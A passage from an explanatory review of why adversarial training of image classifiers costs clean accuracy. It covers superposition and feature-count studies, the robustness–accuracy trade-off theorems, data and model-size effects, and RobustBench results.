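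The attack is much larger than any of the small features. Its radius is a tenth of the average input norm, which depends almost entirely on the large features. At a sparsity of 0.90, the radius is about 0.9, while no small feature exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can switch about 20 small features on or off at once (0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.9). Storing the small features gains the model almost nothing and gives the attacker more to exploit, so many other methods that penalize sensitivity would probably drop them too.

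The planted features also differ from the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, which can be very useful for predicting labels. This setup has no labels, and a feature affects the loss only through its size. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup is an approximation. It shows that adversarial training can remove features that are small relative to the attack, but it is not evidence that accuracy would fall much as a result. The original toy model allows a better test because its loss can give each feature its own importance. Small features with high importance would be fragile, and losing them would raise the loss substantially.

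Elimadi also found more harmful interference among the dropped features than among the kept ones, and suggested this as another reason for dropping them. But the calculation first rescales the columns, so a column shorter than 0.01 counts as much as a full-length one. A column that short causes almost no interference, and its direction may be mostly noise left over from training.

### Counting features from a layer's activity

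Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition in classifiers. They avoided weight norms, which depend on scale, and counted features from each layer's activity instead:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's outputs, with four times as many features as the layer has units.
2. Add up each feature's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all features to get its share pᵢ.
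3. Compute the effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because the layer relies mostly on one feature. Dividing F by the number of units gives features per unit, and Bereska and colleagues count anything above 1 as superposition. In toy models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed directly from the weights.

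Adversarial training changed this count in both directions, depending on the network's width:

| Network | Dataset | Effect of adversarial training on the feature count |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8–32 units | MNIST | Falls |
| One hidden layer, 128–512 units | MNIST | Rises |
| ResNet-18, a quarter of the usual width | CIFAR-10 | Hardly changes |
| ResNet-18, twice the usual width | CIFAR-10 | Rises strongly |

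In the widest ResNet-18, the feature count rose by nearly 80 times its starting value per unit of ε. At a typical radius of 8/255, that would make the count about 3.5 times as high as after standard training. At the usual width, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the last two stages. This agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that the late layers of robust CIFAR-10 models have much more varied filters than those of standard models.

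Harder tasks had the opposite effect to wider networks. Bereska and colleagues trained networks on two, three, five or ten classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training up to doubled the feature count with two classes but cut it by up to 60% with ten, with the largest drops in early layers. With three classes, a radius of 0.1 raised the count, but a radius of 0.3 pushed it below its starting value. The counts also fell more on Fashion-MNIST, the harder dataset.

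Bereska and colleagues explain both patterns by the ratio of a task's demands to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, which they call abundance, while a network without it has to drop features, which they call scarcity. Some results don't fit this explanation, such as two-class networks that occasionally had lower feature counts than three-class ones. The trend for ResNet-18 also rests on only four widths.

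### How far the counts can be trusted

An entropy-based count can rise without any new features. If the shares of four features change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.25 each, F rises from 2.6 to 4 with the same features. Some of the increase in wide networks might come from adversarial training spreading activity more evenly across the same features.

The scale of a layer's activity can also affect the count. Bereska and colleagues gave every autoencoder the same sparsity penalty of 0.1. Doubling the layer's outputs quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the penalty, so the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the error. In their tests, a weak penalty let the count keep growing as they enlarged the autoencoder. Adversarial training could therefore raise the count artificially if it increases the scale of a layer's outputs. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem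 by standardizing each network's activity first.

Even so, the studies conflict less than they seem to. The toy model has to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, so space is scarce by design, as it is in the narrow MNIST networks. ResNet-18 has to separate 1,000 classes on ImageNet using a final layer with 512 dimensions, but only ten classes on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training could plausibly reduce superposition when space is scarce and increase the number of features when there is room for more. Applying both measures to the same networks would test this.

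The scarcity explanation predicts that wider networks lose less accuracy, because they have less need to drop features. Pang and colleagues found that doubling the width of an adversarially trained network raised its clean accuracy, but by only 0.9 points. Adversarially trained ResNet-18s also usually lose several points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Bereska and colleagues saw the feature count rise most. A smaller total number of features is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss in wide networks. Such a network could still lose features that help on clean images while gaining more that only help against attacks, and the count would not distinguish the two kinds.

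## Competing explanations of the lost accuracy

So far, no single change in the weights accounts for most of the accuracy that adversarial training loses. Some researchers start from the task and the training data instead, and they have proposed three explanations:

- **Conflict.** The most robust classifier is less accurate on clean inputs than the most accurate one, even with unlimited data.
- **Shortage of data.** Some classifier is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training needs more examples than standard training to find it.
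- **Failure to fit.** The network is too small, or too hard to train, to classify the attacked training examples correctly.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Error on attacked training examples | Effect of more data on the accuracy loss | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Can be zero on a small training set, but not with unlimited data | A loss remains | A loss remains |
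| Shortage of data | Low, with a large generalization gap | The loss shrinks towards zero | Little change |
| Failure to fit | High, with a small generalization gap | Little change | The loss shrinks |

Training error can show that a network failed to fit its training data, but it can't distinguish too little data from a real conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, because a large network can memorize a small training set even if the task contains such a conflict. Only adding data can distinguish the two. A classifier that makes no errors under attack also makes none on clean inputs, so if the conflict is real, some attacked examples must be misclassified once there is enough data.

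More than one explanation can be true of the same network.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict in a simple task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

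With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which changes each one's mean to −0.03y and reduces the accuracy of their average to about 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Averaging the weak features is more accurate under attack only when ε is below about 0.014.

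Adversarial training at ε = 0.06 must therefore set the weights on the weak features to zero, as the theorem that Chalasani and colleagues proved for linear classifiers also implies. The number of nonzero weights falls from 10,000 to one, and in this model that sparsity causes the 4.9-point drop in clean accuracy.

A nonlinear classifier can't escape the conflict either. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean error rate of at most e satisfies

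$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The limit exists because an input whose strong feature is right, but whose weak features an attacker has reversed, looks the same to the classifier as a clean input whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Following the strong feature is correct in the first case, which covers 95% of attacked inputs, and wrong in the second, which covers 5% of clean ones, so each point of clean error gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

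In linear classifiers for MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that standard training gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while adversarial training gave no weight to features below a certain threshold of predictiveness. Standard training on only the more predictive features produced a robust classifier without using adversarial examples. Adding the weaker features back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

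It is less clear whether photographs contain such a conflict. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that they don't, because the attacks are supposed to be too small for people to notice, which would make people both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues point out, however, that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

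The premise that people don't notice the attacks is also partly false. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network at ε = 8/255. Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and each was at least 21 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team concluded that 727 of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. On 39% of those 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

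If a permitted perturbation can turn a picture of one animal into a convincing picture of another, no classifier can be right about both. So CIFAR-10 seems to contain some conflict at this radius, but the 727 images are only about 7% of the test set, and they limit robust accuracy much more directly than clean accuracy.

### Attacks that need not cost accuracy

Whether adversarial training trades accuracy for robustness depends on which input directions the attacker can perturb. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁, x₂ is irrelevant, and a linear classifier trained on a small dataset has weights (1, 0.5). If the attacker can change only x₂, adversarial training shrinks the second weight, which makes the classifier both more robust and more accurate. If the attacker can change x₁, every accurate classifier is vulnerable, because it has to use x₁.

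*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in linear classifiers with many normally distributed features. The attacker could make larger changes in some directions than in others. When the attack focused on directions unrelated to the label, training with a large enough radius eliminated all the errors that the attack added. When it focused on the direction that determines the label, the total error under attack was lowest at one training radius and rose at larger ones.

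The features also determine whether a trade-off remains with unlimited data. Tanner and colleagues proved that if all the features are equally robust, the training radius stops mattering as data accumulate. Clean and robust errors both approach those of standard training, presumably because the attack shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. If two groups of features differ in robustness, the radius still matters, and moving protection from the more robust group to the less robust one raises the clean error but reduces the number of correct answers that an attack can reverse. The model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones is an extreme case of this difference.

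### A staircase that needs more data

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a problem in which adversarial training loses accuracy even though accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The inputs are mostly the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, with a few shifted up or down by ε. The correct output is the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase. The staircase is the most accurate predictor possible, and shifting an input by ε never changes its output. Standard and adversarial training both fit a smooth curve to the data, with a penalty on curvature.

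Suppose ε = 0.25 and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with no noise. Standard training fits the straight line y = x, which is right at every whole number and wrong by only 0.25 at the rare shifted inputs. Adversarial training also requires each shifted input to keep its original output, such as 4 at both 3.75 and 4.25, so its curve rises in steps and nearly levels off after 4. The smoothest curve that meets these requirements predicts about 4.5 at x = 8, where the line gives the correct answer of 8. The added requirements are all correct, but together they make the curve less accurate at inputs outside the training set.

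In simulations, this disadvantage shrank as the training set grew. Once the data covered all the steps, adversarial training became more accurate than standard training because it also handled the shifted inputs correctly.

The adversarially trained curve had the larger norm, measured by its curvature, at every sample size, including those where it was more accurate. A large norm can therefore accompany lost accuracy without causing it, and this may be true of the VGG networks. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct output the same for every input, the robust predictor was a flat line, and adversarial training was more accurate at every sample size.

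Linear regression has the same problem. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 2). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1 changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 2), which halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. If both variances are 1, the error falls to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that correct extra examples never raise the clean error of this kind of model when all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

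They also analysed a remedy called robust self-training. In this method, a standard model labels extra unlabelled inputs, and adversarial training then uses both the original and the newly labelled data. For linear regression without noise, they proved that the resulting clean error is no higher than with standard training, and that the robust error equals the clean error.

### What more data does on CIFAR-10

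The fairest test of added data gives standard and adversarial training the same images. Raghunathan and colleagues did this in 2019, training wide residual networks on between one-fortieth and all of the CIFAR-10 training images. The accuracy loss shrank as the number of images grew, as we would expect if a shortage of data caused it. They expect the loss to disappear with enough data, but that extrapolates well beyond the 50,000 available images. They also used perturbation radii of at most 4/255, half the usual size.

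Tsipras and colleagues reported the opposite trend under ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on MNIST to incomplete training, because it disappeared when they chose the starting weights differently. On CIFAR-10 the two findings may be compatible, since Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training could slightly improve accuracy with only about 100 training images. The loss may first appear and then shrink as the dataset grows.

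On CIFAR-10, self-training recovered only part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, raising it from 87.3% to 89.7%, compared with 95.2% for standard training. It also raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 62.5%.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists larger gains. The figures in the table come from three papers on the leaderboard: *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). In a name like WideResNet-28-10, 28 is the depth in layers and 10 is the width relative to a basic network.

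| Year | Network | Additional training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic images | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% | 67.31% |

In the 2020 paper, additional images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. The 2023 network was trained on a fifth as many synthetic images as the 2021 one but was 4.9 points more accurate on clean images. Better image generators probably explain much of this difference, though the training recipes also differed. Bartoldson and colleagues varied image quality while keeping the recipe nearly fixed and also found that better images gave better results.

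The data removed less of the accuracy loss than these gains suggest. The standard models usually used for comparison were trained without synthetic images, and some of them might also have improved with 20 million more examples.

### What larger networks do

Failure to fit the training data is a poor explanation for the accuracy that the older CIFAR-10 models lost. The adversarially trained wide residual network with 87.3% accuracy on clean test images had 100% accuracy on its training images, both clean and attacked. The VGG networks fit their training images almost as well.

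A network can get a perfect training score by memorizing 50,000 attacked images and still be unable to represent a function that is robust around every other image. Newer models also fit their training data less closely. Xiao and colleagues contrast an earlier ResNet, which had nearly 100% robust accuracy in training and 47% in testing, with later methods that reach about 80% in training and 60% in testing. As overfitting declines, failure to fit the training data could account for more of the remaining error.

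Varying network size tests this more directly. The next table compares RobustBench entries from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which used 1 million synthetic images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which used 100 million. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
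|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% / 56.66% | 87.35% / 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 87.50% / 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% / 64.20% | 88.74% / 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% / 64.58% | not listed |

Larger networks were consistently more robust, but their clean accuracy soon stopped improving. With more synthetic images, the smallest network gained 3.8 points of clean accuracy, almost exactly what it would have gained from being enlarged to a WideResNet-28-10. Its low accuracy with 1 million images was therefore not the best a network of its size could reach. Standard networks also become more accurate with size. Bunzel lists 93.02% for a ResNet-18 and 96.0% for a WideResNet-28-10, so much of the accuracy gained by enlarging an adversarially trained network doesn't narrow its gap to a standard network of the same size.

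Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the effects of size and data together. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the test loss with formulas that take this form for synthetic images of perfect quality:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities are determined by the fit. The first term, which corresponds to failure to fit, shrinks as the network grows. The second term shrinks as the amount of data grows. E remains however large N and D become, so it includes any conflict.

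In two versions of the fit, E is 0.48 and 0.52, and the predicted total losses for a training budget of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations are 0.53 and 0.56. E would therefore make up at least 90% of the loss at that scale. But the loss combines performance on clean and attacked images, and E also includes anything else that scaling can't fix, such as mislabelled images or weaknesses of the training method, so the 90% figure isn't the share of lost clean accuracy caused by conflict.

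The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. This is close to the 90.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people, although their estimate assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right.

More training data can also make up for a smaller network. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous best network had 267 million weights and reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

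### The strongest models in 2026

Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard's records are still from 2023 and 2024. The table lists the leading results against ℓ∞ attacks, with each model's robust accuracy taken as the lowest under any reported attack.

| Dataset and ε | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
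| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MixedNUTS, an ensemble | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operator, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high. That figure may not be the record either. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a very large vision transformer, trained on a billion-image dataset, beat the previous best ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points.

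Most research uses much smaller models. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a PreActResNet-18 and lists 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the method of Wu and colleagues, which perturbs the weights during training. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached 54.10% clean and 25.16% robust accuracy. The best single network on CIFAR-10 is over 12 points more accurate on clean images, mainly because it is larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

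The strongest models' loss of accuracy depends heavily on which standard model they are compared with. The WideResNet-94-16 is 1.1 points below the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, but 5.8 points below the best standard model of any kind, which has 99.5% accuracy.

The average accuracy loss of 17.47 points that Bunzel reports for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts one model with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its standard counterpart, which implies that the counterpart has 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for that substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The loss would be only 5.6 points if the model were compared with a standard WideResNet-28-10, which Bunzel lists at 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

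MixedNUTS combines a robust network with a more accurate standard one, without further training. Robust networks of similar size, trained on 50 million synthetic images, have about 93.3% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy. Compared with these networks, the ensemble has about 2 points more clean accuracy and roughly 1 point less robust accuracy. A conflict between accuracy and robustness is unlikely to account for all of those 2 points, unless stronger attacks on the ensemble reveal a larger loss of robustness.

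### When a weight change counts as a cause

A change in the weights should count as a cause of lost accuracy only if it varies with the amount of accuracy lost when the rest of training, including the attack radius, stays fixed. Otherwise, the two could be correlated only because a larger radius causes both.

Reversing the change must also recover clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. If robust accuracy were allowed to fall, almost anything that weakens the defence would pass, including training with a smaller ε.

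The obvious experiment is to train several networks at the same radius, varying the strength of a penalty that pushes the suspected property back towards its value in a standard network, and then measure each network's clean and robust accuracy. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is noise. Any penalty can change accuracy by slowing or stabilizing training, so the experiment also needs a control penalty that doesn't affect the suspected property.

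The existing interventions don't meet this standard. Stronger weight decay shrank the norms of the VGG networks but eventually left them unable to fit the attacked images. Imposing sparsity on small networks changed the weights without an attack, so it didn't test whether reversing sparsity helps an adversarially trained network. Pruning 99% of a robust ResNet-18's weights raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness by 4 points.

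A weight change can fail the second condition and still be relevant. In the model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, restoring the weak features' weights would recover the lost accuracy but destroy the robustness. The classifier becomes robust by removing those weights, so no adjustment to them can recover the accuracy without reducing robustness.
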